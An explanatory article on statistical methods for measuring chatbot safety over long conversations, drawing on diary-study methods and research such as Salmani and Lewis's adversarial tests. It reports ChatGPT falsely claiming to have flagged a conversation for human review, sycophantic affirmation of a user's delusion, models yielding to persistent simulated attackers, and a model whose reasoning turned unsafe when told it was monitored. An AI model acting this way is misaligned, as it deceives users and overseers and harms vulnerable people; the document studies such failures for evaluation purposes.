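# Measuring how safety behaviour changes over the turns of a long conversation

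## What a long safety test records, and how it resembles a diary study

Developers and outside researchers run safety tests on chatbots to measure how often the underlying language model writes something harmful, such as a dangerous medical dose or instructions for a weapon. The traditional test is one request and one reply, but testers increasingly let the conversation continue for ten, fifty or a hundred turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. They usually publish a single average per model, although the data are repeated measurements of each conversation, in order. Psychologists collect the same kind of data when people keep diaries, as do physicians when they follow patients. The methods for analysing such data are decades old, but researchers have only recently begun to apply them to language models.

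Some of the interest in long conversations comes from cases in which people were harmed over weeks of chatting. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a new mathematics and that the fate of the world rested on him. Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. They run to more than a million words. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the exchange took 300 hours and the delusion lasted about three weeks. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report itself, it told him several times that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no means of doing so.

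Adler also ran the transcripts through classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI had developed and released as part of research with MIT. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Both figures cover the whole episode, so they don't show whether ChatGPT agreed with everything from the first day, became more agreeable gradually, or switched at a particular exchange. The difference matters because Adler recommends nudging users to end long sessions and start fresh ones, which would do little about a model that is sycophantic from its first message.

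Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged the general problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that violates the safeguards. It gave no figures for how often this happens or how late. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved responses to people in distress. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Each figure is again a single number for a whole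 set of conversations.

### One test from start to finish

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran a test that is long by current standards. They wrote two scenarios, the fixed starting material from which a tester generates many conversations. Each scenario was a harmful opening request, one for specialised medical advice and the other about weapon construction. The model under test replied to the request. A second copy of the same model, instructed to play a persistent user, read the reply and wrote the next message, and the two copies continued to alternate. Llama Guard, a classifier built to label text as safe or unsafe, served as the judge and labelled every reply. In other studies, the judge may be a general-purpose language model or a human.

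Salmani and Lewis number messages rather than turns, starting from zero, so their greatest "depth" of 101 is the model's 51st reply, or 51 turns. A language model's output is partly random, so the same scenario produces a different conversation each time. Salmani and Lewis generated 2,500 long conversations for each combination of three models and two opening requests, for a total of 15,000 conversations and 765,000 labelled replies.

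Other studies differ in who the user is and how they score the conversation. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, one language model plays a user from a persona card and a written situation, and the judge gives one verdict on the whole dialogue, identifying the offending turns if the verdict is unsafe. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), the simulated user is a child, each reply receives a quality score, and the researchers compute how fast the score falls per turn. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected real logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 82 messages, or 41 turns, each. A language model scored messages from 0 to 10 for each of 28 behaviours, and for most behaviours the researchers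 counted the behaviour as present if the score was seven or more.

When the judge scores every reply, the record is a table with one row per turn. Each row holds the model, the scenario, the conversation, the turn number and the turn score. Turns belong to a conversation, conversations to a scenario, and a tester usually runs every scenario on every model. Here are 18 invented scores from one model, on a scale from 0 (plainly harmful) to 10 (entirely safe), with each conversation laid out along one line to save space:

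| Conversation | Scenario | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |

The ordered scores of one conversation are its trajectory. A's is nearly flat, B's slides, and C's drops once and stays down.

### The basic quantities

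The average of all 18 scores is 6.5. Conversation A averages two points above that, and the other two average one point below it. This is between-conversation variation, or how much conversations differ in their average score. Within-conversation variation is movement around a conversation's own average, as when C drops to 3 at turn 4, 2.5 points below its average of 5.5. Statisticians measure both by squaring the distances and adding them up, because the two parts then add up exactly to the total variation. In the table the total is 92.5, of which 36 is between conversations and 56.5 is within them.

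The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation that lies between conversations, here 36/92.5, or 39%. (Software corrects for the imprecision of averaging only six scores, which here changes the third decimal.) If the value is near one, each conversation keeps to its own level, so scoring more of its turns adds little. Knowing which conversation a score came from doesn't help predict it when the value is near zero. Some of the 39% may come from differences between scenarios, but one conversation from scenario 2 isn't enough to separate these from differences between conversations. *Stable Personas* (2026) has enough data to try. It had seven models play human characters in 1,370 conversations of 18 turns, collected 12,201 ratings at turns 6, 12 and 18, and divided the variation among model, persona, prompt, conversation and turn.

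Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each turn's score and the previous turn's score. Calculating it for one conversation means subtracting the conversation's average from each score, multiplying each difference by the one from the previous turn, adding up the products and dividing by the sum of the squared differences. The result is 0.5 for B (8.75/17.5) and also 0.5 for C, so it can't be used to tell a steady slide from a single drop. For A it is −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero on six turns.

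Autocorrelation is easy to confuse with carry-over, the effect of one turn's behaviour on the next after the conversation's usual level is taken out. Measuring all 18 scores from the overall average of 6.5 gives the pooled table an autocorrelation of 0.62, while measuring each score from its own conversation's average gives 0.48. The first figure is higher because A's usual level is high, so its high scores follow other high scores even without carry-over. Even 0.48 overstates carry-over, since B's steady decline would produce autocorrelation whether or not any reply influenced the next.

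A random effect is a quantity that varies from conversation to conversation and that the analyst describes by a distribution, normally with an average and a spread. The starting level can be one. So can the slope: straight lines fitted to the three trajectories fall by 0.2, 1.0 and 1.3 points per turn, an average of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.56. (The line for C is the steepest of the three, although C never slides at all.)

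Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Suppose the model's scores truly fall by an average of 0.83 points per turn and the slopes vary as much as they do here. With three conversations, a standard t-test on the slopes at the usual 5% threshold will detect the decline about 31% of the time. With ten conversations, it will detect the decline more than 95% of the time. The table is an example of a missed decline, since all three slopes point downwards but the test does not reach the threshold.

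### What diary researchers ask

Psychologists use the term "intensive longitudinal data" for many closely spaced measurements of each of many people. The earliest examples Bolger and Laurenceau could find for *Intensive Longitudinal Methods* (2013) are two 1913 studies of how people used their time. Today, participants fill in a diary once a day, answer short phone surveys several times a day, or wear a sensor that records heart rate or movement by the minute (Courtney and Dunton, *Intensive Longitudinal Data Collection Methods in Health Research*, 2026).

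Sources differ on how many measurements count as intensive. Bolger and Laurenceau set the minimum at five, because five points are just enough to fit one person's starting level and trend, plus the influence of the previous value and of one outside cause. *Manipulation of Intensive Longitudinal Data* gives 10 to 50 as typical, and Schuurman (2023), in *About Intensive Longitudinal Data*, suggests more than 25. A 51-turn conversation is long enough by all three standards.

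Diary studies measure the same person repeatedly because comparisons between people are a poor guide to what happens within one person. Hamaker and Grasman (2015) use typing as an example in *To center or not to center?* Fast typists tend to be experienced and make fewer errors than slow ones, but any given typist makes more errors when hurrying. Similarly, in safety testing, a lower overall score in conversations with a pushy user does not show that a model's score falls at the turns where the user pushes.

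Repeated measurements let researchers study how a person changes over time, such as whether symptoms fall steadily during treatment or follow a curve over the day. In the invented table, this means looking at the slopes.

Diary studies can also measure how one moment affects the next. Hamaker and Grasman describe each person as having a usual level and temporary departures from it. They use "inertia" for the fraction of a departure that remains at the next measurement, which is typically between 0 and 0.6 in psychological studies. With an inertia of 0.5, half of a bad mood remains at the next measurement and a quarter at the one after. Studies they cite found higher inertia in people who were more neurotic or depressed. The equivalent for a chatbot is how much an unsafe reply worsens the next one, and how many turns the effect lasts.

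A long safety test can also record when a break occurs. *Transitions in depression* separates the question of whether symptoms return after people stop taking antidepressants from the questions of when they return and whether they do so gradually or suddenly. Questionnaires filled in months later are unreliable on the timing, but frequent ratings can show it much more precisely. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* reanalyses the records of a man with a history of major depression who rated his mental state ten times a day for almost eight months. He began to taper his medication after 41 days of baseline measurement and relapsed around day 127, so researchers can check whether his ratings had shifted beforehand. Conversations B and C have identical averages but differ in when the break occurs.

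### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

Each conversation in a long safety test corresponds to a participant in a diary study, and each turn to a diary entry. Bolger and Laurenceau allow for units other than individuals, such as couples or groups. Conversations stop at different lengths, much as participants miss entries. Multilevel models, which estimate the typical pattern and the differences between units together, can handle these unequal numbers of measurements. Participants also tend to behave differently because someone is studying them, which Courtney and Dunton call reactivity. This has a counterpart in safety tests, and *CompanionSafe* withholds the test's purpose and scoring criteria from the model under test.

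The first problem with the comparison is timing. Diary entries have clock times, so an inertia of 0.5 per hour can be converted to 0.25 over two hours. Conversation turns have an order but no fixed spacing. A user may reply in ten seconds or the next day, and the model receives the same text either way unless the software adds a timestamp. Turns also vary in length, and Moore and colleagues note that real users upload whole documents in a single message. A carry-over of 0.5 per turn therefore can't be converted into a rate per minute or per word.

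In a diary study, the two o'clock phone survey goes out whatever the participant answered at noon, but a chatbot's user reacts to each reply. Schessl (2026) describes this loop in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*. The model's reply depends on everything written so far, the user's next message depends on that reply, and the following reply depends on both. Falling scores could therefore mean that the model is yielding or that the user is pressing harder. To help distinguish these, Salmani and Lewis had their classifier label the simulated user's messages as well. A tester, unlike a psychologist, can also return to an earlier turn and rerun the conversation from there.

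The loop also makes it harder to define a conversation's usual level. A conversation has no level before its first turn, unlike a diarist, who had a typical mood before the study started. The scenario and the early replies largely create that level.

The most important difference is what the sample represents. Two hundred diarists have separate histories, so the spread of their slopes is evidence about people in general. Two hundred conversations with one model from one scenario are runs of the same program from the same opening text, so they will usually be more alike than people are. Their spread shows how much chance matters for that model in that scenario. The 15,000 long conversations that Salmani and Lewis generated come from three models and two opening requests. They are enough to measure those six combinations very precisely, but with only two requests, the sample size is two for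 conclusions about safety behaviour on harmful requests in general.

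## What averages over turns and conversations hide

A tester with a table of turn scores, one row per conversation and one column per turn, can summarise it in three ways. Averaging each row gives one score per conversation, and a model's published safety score is often the mean of these. Averaging each column gives the average score at each turn, which the tester can plot as a curve. The tester can also report only the last column, which shows how the conversations ended.

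The invented table of conversations A, B and C shows what each summary loses. B and C have the same row average, 5.5, although B declined steadily and C dropped once. The column averages are 8.3, 8.0, 7.3, 5.7, 5.0 and 4.7, which look like a gradual decline even though A barely changed and C fell all at once. The last scores are 8, 3 and 3, so they don't distinguish B from C either. A fourth conversation that fell to 2 at turn 2 and recovered to 8 by turn 6 would have the same last score as A.

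Averaging a conversation's scores across its row of the table hides their order, since rearranging them would give the same average. The curve of average scores at each turn hides which scores came from the same conversation, because swapping scores between conversations within a column would leave it unchanged. The last column alone doesn't show how the conversations scored on earlier turns.

### Two worlds with the same curve

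Imagine two models, A and B, each tested in a very large number of conversations. Each of model A's conversations has a 5% chance of breaking at each turn, and from then on every reply is unsafe. Model B's reply at turn t is safe with probability 0.95^t, regardless of whether its earlier replies were safe. That probability is 95% at turn 1, 90% at turn 2 and 60% at turn 10.

In world A, the reply at turn t is safe only if no failure has occurred in t turns, each with a 5% risk, so the probability that it is safe is also 0.95^t. The two curves are therefore identical, but the share of conversations with at least one failure is very different. In world A it is 1 − 0.95^t, or about 40% by turn 10. In world B, replies are independent, so the probability that all ten are safe is 0.95 × 0.95^2 × … × 0.95^10 = 0.95^55, or about 6%, which means about 94% of conversations have failed at least once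 by then.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies at this turn, both worlds | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| Conversations with a failure so far, world A | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| Conversations with a failure so far, world B | 5% | 54% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The other two summaries are also the same in both worlds. Over 20 turns, 61% of all replies and 36% of last replies are safe. Shuffling each column of a very large world A table independently turns it into world B, because this keeps each column's share of safe replies but removes the link between one turn and the next.

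A ten-turn conversation contains 2.4 unsafe replies on average in both worlds, but they are spread differently among users. In world A, 40% of users receive about six each and the rest receive none, while in world B nearly everyone receives some, typically two or three. A monitor that ends a conversation at its first unsafe reply would interrupt 40% of ten-turn conversations in world A and 94% in world B. All the replies it prevented in world A would have been unsafe, whereas many of those it prevented in world B would have been safe.

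A tester who kept the whole table can easily tell worlds A and B apart. After an unsafe reply at turn 10, the next reply is never safe in world A but is safe 57% of the time in world B. A 20-turn conversation averages 7.8 unsafe replies in both worlds, but the standard deviation is 7.4 in world A and 2.0 in world B.

A reader who has only the published curve can still put limits on the share of conversations with at least one failure by turn 10. That share is at least the largest share of unsafe replies at any one turn up to then, here 40%, and at most the sum of the unsafe shares over those turns. Here the sum is more than 100%, so it rules nothing out. World A is exactly at the lower limit. Reading "60% safe at turn 10" as "60% of conversations were safe through turn 10" assumes the most favourable case the curve allows.

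World A also shows that an average can decline smoothly even when no single conversation does, since each one is entirely safe until it breaks. Real models probably fall somewhere between the two worlds, and they differ in how they fail. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested whether models would abandon factual answers over eight rounds of pressure. Some trajectories oscillated and others gave way at the end. Claude 4.5 had 94 oscillating trajectories, while Grok-3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS kept their reasoning stable through all eight rounds. The paper measured accuracy rather than safety, but averaging over the rounds would hide these differences in either case.

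### The same dispute about learning curves

Psychologists met this problem when studying how animals learn. The review *Slow or sudden* traces the objection to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted that researchers could learn about an organism's behaviour only by studying it as an individual. Most of the field nevertheless began averaging over groups of small animals, and learning came to look slow and gradual. In 1956 Estes warned that an unlimited variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites this warning and applies it to people learning to sort objects by a rule. Each person may discover the rule suddenly, but at different times, so the average at any point mixes people who have discovered it with people who haven't.

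Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam took the argument further in 2004. They examined records of individual animals from several kinds of conditioning experiment and found that responses often appeared more abruptly than theories of gradual learning would predict. They argued that the smooth learning curve was a product of averaging. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, sets out the mathematics, which is that of world A with learning in place of failure. If each animal switches suddenly from not responding to responding fully, and the chance of switching is the same on every trial, the group average follows the same exponential curve that theories of gradual learning predict.

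Harris then tested whether individual rats switched suddenly. A light or sound came on 20 times a day for 18 days, each time followed by a food pellet, and he counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray while the signal was on. The daily averages fitted an exponential curve almost perfectly. Harris also fitted a separate curve to each of the 22 rats' data, using a type of curve that could show either a sudden step or a slow climb. The rats' response rates began to rise anywhere from trial 3 to trial 113, but then rose fairly gradually. One typical rat took 75 trials to get from 10% to 90% of its final rate.

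Gallistel and colleagues were right that the group curve could not show whether individuals changed gradually or suddenly, but the individual curves for Harris's rats were gradual too. Averaging can make sudden changes look gradual, but that is not evidence that the changes were sudden. A safety tester who sees a smooth decline in the average should look at individual conversations before deciding whether the model's behaviour changes gradually or suddenly.

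Single trajectories are hard to interpret because they are noisy. Harris's fitted curves explained only about 30% of the trial-to-trial variation in a rat's behaviour, and a safe/unsafe label contains less information than a count of responses. A common remedy is to line up the records at each individual's moment of change before averaging. Morris and Bouton did this with rats in 2006 and found a very abrupt jump immediately after the change. But lining up noisy records at their largest jumps will produce a jump in the average even if the underlying change was gradual.

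### When a group describes its members

Estes and Gallistel were concerned with the shape of a curve. In *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), Molenaar asked more generally when a group statistic also describes the individuals in the group. His answer came from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that began in the physics of heat. A process is "ergodic" if following one individual for a long time gives the same averages, spreads and correlations as measuring many individuals at one moment. Hamaker and Schuurman explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* (2025) that each individual's process must be stable, so that the time of measurement doesn't matter, and that all individuals must share the same process, including the same average level.

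Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, notes that learning, adaptation and development all involve growth or decline, which breaks the stability condition. A model whose safety falls over a conversation breaks it too. In both worlds above, every conversation follows the same rules and 60% of replies at turn 10 are safe, but the share of safe replies within a single conversation would fall to zero if it continued indefinitely. A test with several scenarios probably breaks the other condition as well, because conversations that begin from different requests tend to settle at different levels.

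Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, reanalysed six datasets of repeated measurements to test how well group results apply to individuals. In one dataset, 78 people, some with anxiety or depression and some healthy, had rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. For each dataset, Fisher and colleagues treated everyone's first measurement as one group study, everyone's second as another, and so on, then compared the results with those from each person's own series. The averages agreed to some degree, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups.

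Correlations could also differ between groups and individuals. In the groups, people who felt more fear always avoided more, but over time some individuals showed no such link and a few showed the reverse, approaching situations more when they were afraid. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes this as one of the more striking results.

A developer who wants to know how many unsafe replies a model will produce across a million ten-turn conversations needs only the average, and the answer is 2.4 million in both worlds. But the average may not describe a typical conversation, and a narrow error bar around it is not evidence that individual conversations stay close to it.

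### What turn-by-turn scores have shown

Most published results from chatbot tests aren't detailed enough to avoid this mistake. According to Salmani and Lewis, existing multi-turn benchmarks are typically three to ten turns long and give each model an aggregate safety score. OpenAI's improvement figures for its long test conversations are also aggregates. A few studies from 2026 published results by turn.

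Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, after users protested that GPT-4o's successors had lost its warmth. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship, each with ten fixed user messages. Keeman and Keeman ran every scenario five times on each model, which gave 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including empathy, recognising a crisis and avoiding harmful advice.

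The overall averages for empathy were almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83. Crisis detection rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while advice safety fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The gaps were much wider at particular turns. In a scenario where a 17-year-old discloses self-harm, GPT-4o's average for crisis detection was 6.76 over the whole conversation but 3.6 at turns 2 and 3, when the user was first describing the self-harm. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

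The 3.6 is also a column average, and it hides a similar split. Its standard deviation across the five runs was 3.3. GPT-4o missed the crisis in two of them, with some scores of 0 or 1, although the scale is described as starting at 1. A user therefore faced a substantial chance that GPT-4o would not recognise the crisis at all, rather than a uniformly weak response.

Averages over whole conversations looked better partly because scores usually returned to 9 or 10 in the last three turns, as the scripted user's problem resolved. Scoring only the last reply would have been even more misleading. In a scenario about suicidal thoughts, GPT-4o started at 6.0 and GPT-5-mini at 8.6. GPT-4o caught up only around turns 9 and 10, after the user had made the crisis completely explicit.

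In another scenario, a manipulative user pressed for unsafe medical advice. All three models' advice scores fell at turn 2. GPT-4o then alternated between lapses and recoveries, while o4-mini stayed at 3 or 4 through the middle of the conversation. GPT-4o averaged 7.58 and o4-mini averaged 5.84. These averages rank the two models correctly but don't show that they failed in different ways. Keeman and Keeman recommend reporting how many turns in a row a model stays unsafe.

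Keeman and Keeman have little evidence for any single turn, however. Within a scenario, each model's score at each turn is based on only five runs. In the self-harm scenario, all five GPT-5-mini conversations scored higher than all five GPT-4o ones, but the reported p-value is 0.036. That is above the 0.0167 threshold they set for comparing pairs of models, so the result misses the threshold unless they had already corrected the p-value. The 70 conversations per model also cover only 14 scenarios, so they are less varied than 70 separate scenarios would be. Human experts have not checked the scores, and the scoring tool belongs to the first author's company.

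Fixed scripts also make it impossible to separate the effect of turn number from the effect of content. When all three models' scores dipped at turn 8 of a scenario about losing a job, the user had just mentioned sleeping pills and resignation. The same message at turn 3 might have produced the same dip.

Salmani and Lewis had the opposite strengths, with thousands of conversations but only two opening requests. Alongside the 51-turn conversations, they ran a shorter experiment in which they generated two alternatives for every message, from the model and the user alike, and followed every branch to the model's sixth reply. The shares of safe replies were:

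| Model | Request | Turn 1 | Turn 6 | Turn 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

All six combinations fell steeply over the first few turns and slowly afterwards. GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 points on the medical request between turns 1 and 6, then 18 more over the next 45 turns. Measuring any of this decline requires testing past the first reply, but six turns would have been enough to capture most of it.

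The columns don't show whether a model that gives an unsafe reply stays unsafe or later recovers. If conversations never recovered, as in world A, GPT-OSS-20B's figures would mean that about 13% of the still-safe conversations broke at each early turn and about 1% at each later turn. The rate could have fallen because the model became harder to push into unsafe replies, or because the most fragile conversations broke first. If conversations do recover, the flat later stretch could be a balance between new failures and recoveries. The turn 51 column shows only that at least 56% to 85% of conversations, depending on the model and request, contained an unsafe reply.

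Salmani and Lewis lean towards the explanation that failures persist. Their classifier rated the simulated user's messages as increasingly safe over the conversation, while the model's replies became less safe. They suggest that earlier concessions remain in the text the model reads and make further ones more likely, though they caution that a mild-looking message can still pursue a harmful goal. Their labels could be used to test this directly by comparing replies that follow an unsafe reply with replies at the same turn that follow a safe one. They recommend that future evaluations report the time to the first unsafe response and recovery after partial compliance. These measures need their own models of when a first failure occurs.

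### Scoring only the last reply

Kasu, Lukas and Poppi argue in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (ICML 2026) that a model can adopt an unsafe stance early in a conversation and defend it to the end, while its refusal rate at the last turn looks the same as a sound model's. They tested three small open models that write out their reasoning before each reply. Another language model played a user who kept pressing for restricted technical information over 15 turns. Kasu and colleagues wrote five versions of the tested model's instructions, which differed in what they said about monitoring, and ran 30 conversations for each model and version, for a total of 450 conversations and 6,750 turns. Three judge models voted on whether the reasoning was safe and, separately, whether the visible reply was.

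Separate votes on the reasoning and the reply can reveal an unsafe stance that the reply alone would hide. 84% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's visible replies were safe, both when its instructions said that nobody was watching and when they said that developers were monitoring the conversation for training. But the reasoning and the reply were both safe in 54% of turns in the unwatched version and only 31% in the monitored one. In the remaining safe replies, the model reasoned towards the harmful goal and then refused. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the instructions, because the monitored version also told the model that it secretly wanted to comply with every request.

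These percentages cover all 15 turns. Kasu and colleagues also chart the results at each turn, so readers can estimate the share of safe replies at turn 15, though each point is based on only 30 conversations. The claim about the last turn is more plausible when the reasoning is unsafe but the replies are safe, because a judge who reads only the last reply will see nothing wrong. It is less plausible for another failure they describe, in which a model reasons correctly that it should refuse, produces the harmful text anyway and then repeats it for the rest of the conversation. A judge should catch that at the last turn, but could not tell whether it began at turn 3 or turn 14.

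This second kind of failure was most common in Qwen-4B-Thinking, where it occurred in 62 of the 450 turns under one version of the instructions and became more common as the conversations went on. Even their turn-by-turn chart doesn't show whether these failures were concentrated in a few conversations or spread across many. The total would be roughly the same if eight conversations got stuck in this failure around the halfway point or if each of the 30 conversations had two isolated lapses, mostly late ones.

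## How the turns are produced and scored

A trajectory depends on who wrote the user's messages and who scored the replies, as well as on the model under test. If the user's requests always grow more dangerous as a conversation continues, or the judge grows stricter, scores will fall even when the model hasn't changed. Both problems are hard to correct statistically after the data are collected.

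### Where the user's messages come from

A tester can write every user message in advance, have another language model write them in response to the tested model's replies, or collect real people's conversations.

With a fixed script, every model receives the same words, so differences between users can't explain differences between models. But each message has to make sense whatever the model has replied. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which looks for traces of an unwanted persona in a model's replies, sets rules for its five-turn scripts. The language model that drafts a script sees no replies, may not assume that the chatbot agreed or raised any particular point, and avoids pronouns that depend on a specific answer. The last question should stand on its own, so the researchers can also ask it word for word in a fresh chat. Apart from randomness, any difference between the two answers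 comes from the four earlier turns.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) describes conversations built on pre-written messages as unnatural and shallow. Unlike a scripted user, a simulated user can exploit a concession or answer a refusal, though not necessarily as a person would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with one a simulator wrote from the same point. When real users replied, they pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

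Luna mostly disputed claims that looked factually wrong. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that a judge model considered incorrect, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users, and sometimes argued against the position it was playing. In a test of whether a chatbot gives in to pressure, a user like Luna presses hardest when the chatbot is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to challenges more like real users, but pushed back far more often overall. The size of the problem is uncertain because language models did all the labelling, and there was almost no gap between Luna and real users under one of two alternative judges.

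The choice of user model also affects the results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the customer-service agent under test and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants and found the simulators too cooperative, which raised agents' success rates above the human baseline.

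A tester comparing several models should give them all the same simulated user, preferably a model that isn't being tested, and repeat part of the study with a different simulated user. Salmani and Lewis had each model play its own user, so the differences they found between their three models may partly come from the simulated users. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to simulate the user in conversations with six chatbots.

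Real logs contain no simulated behaviour, but the tester cannot control what people ask or when. Long conversations also differ from short ones in their topics and users, so comparing turn 40 with turn 3 in a set of logs partly means comparing different people.

### Separating turn number from severity

Keeman and Keeman used fixed scripts, which confounded the effect of turn number with that of content. The problem is worst when the user escalates, for example from small talk to suicidal thoughts, or from a chemistry question to a request for a weapon. If the most severe request always comes at turn 10, adjusting for severity can't help, because the data contain no severe requests at turn 2 and no mild ones at turn 10.

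One remedy is to escalate at different speeds. Aquilina and colleagues simulated users in growing distress over 16 turns, on three schedules:

| Schedule | Turns 1–2 | Turns 3–4 | Turns 5–8 | Turns 9–10 | Turns 11–12 | Turns 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | None | None | Mild | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, with risk of harm |
| Long moderate phase | None | Mild | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, with risk of harm |
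| Long mild phase | None | Mild | Mild | Mild | Moderate | Moderate, with risk of harm |

Between turns 3 and 10, users at the same turn differ in distress, so an analyst can separate the effect of distress from that of turn number. This is impossible at turns 13 to 16, because every schedule puts the risk of self-harm or violence there. A fourth schedule with an early disclosure of that risk would make the separation possible. Aquilina and colleagues also ran matched control conversations with the same distress but no delusions, which isolate the effect of delusional content at a given turn and level of distress.

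Another remedy is to keep the difficulty constant. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether models could track things like warehouse stock over 100 turns. It graded the questions on a 12-level scale, calibrated separately for each model, so that harder questions could not explain a fall in accuracy. Salmani and Lewis similarly kept the user's harmful goal fixed, but they point out that the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own earlier replies still grew together.

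The cleanest design uses the same harmful request as a probe in every conversation and inserts it at a randomly chosen turn. All earlier turns are about something harmless. Because the turn is random, conversations probed at turn 3 don't differ systematically in any other way from those probed at turn 30. The difference between their failure rates estimates the effect of the 27 additional turns, with no need to adjust for the severity of the request.

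Adding a test question to a conversation also changes the turns that follow. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, avoided this when measuring how far a chatbot presents itself as a user's only source of support. At each measurement, Chen copied the conversation, added the same neutral question to the copy, scored the answer and discarded the copy. The original conversation continued without the question for up to 36 turns. Copying also lets a tester take measurements at many turns of the same conversation.

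Probes don't always show a decline in safety. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared models' responses to safety queries in the first and last rounds of long dialogues and found that the models refused unsafe queries more often in the last round. Some of this was general caution, since models playing a persona also refused harmless queries more often. The decline that Salmani and Lewis found may depend on a user who pursues the harmful goal throughout.

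*SafeMT* (2025) put the same queries into dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns. Harmful responses generally became more common with length, but a single query could draw one at turns 2 and 8 and not at turns 4 and 6. With one attempt at each length, a tester couldn't tell whether position or chance produced such a pattern.

### Rerunning, branching and replaying

To find out how much of a result is due to chance, a tester can keep the conversation up to a given turn and generate the next reply many times. The share of unsafe replies estimates the failure probability at that turn for that exact history. If the true probability is 5%, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points with 100 reruns and 1.1 with 400. The tester needs to add only one of the replies to the conversation before moving to the next turn. In one of his experiments, Şenol sampled five replies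 at every turn and continued with the first.

Rerunning conversations only from the opening message reveals little about later turns, since each conversation soon has its own history. The branching experiment by Salmani and Lewis covers many histories, with 2,048 paths in each tree by the model's sixth reply, but all of them descend from two first replies. With ten trees for each model and request, the first-turn safety rate is based on 20 replies and the sixth-turn rate on 20,480. Even if all 20 first replies are safe, the true first-turn failure rate could be as high as 14% at the usual one-sided 95% limit.

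Branching can also show what a particular message causes, such as whether an unsafe reply at turn 5 makes later unsafe replies more likely. In ordinary records, conversations with an unsafe fifth reply probably also had pushier users or riskier topics. A tester would have to measure and adjust for these differences, and would probably miss some. With branching, the tester takes a conversation up to the user's fifth message, attaches a safe reply to one copy and an unsafe reply to another, and continues both. The copies are identical up to that reply, so the tester doesn't need to adjust for earlier differences. Averaged over many conversations and reruns, the difference in later unsafe replies is the effect of the fifth reply.

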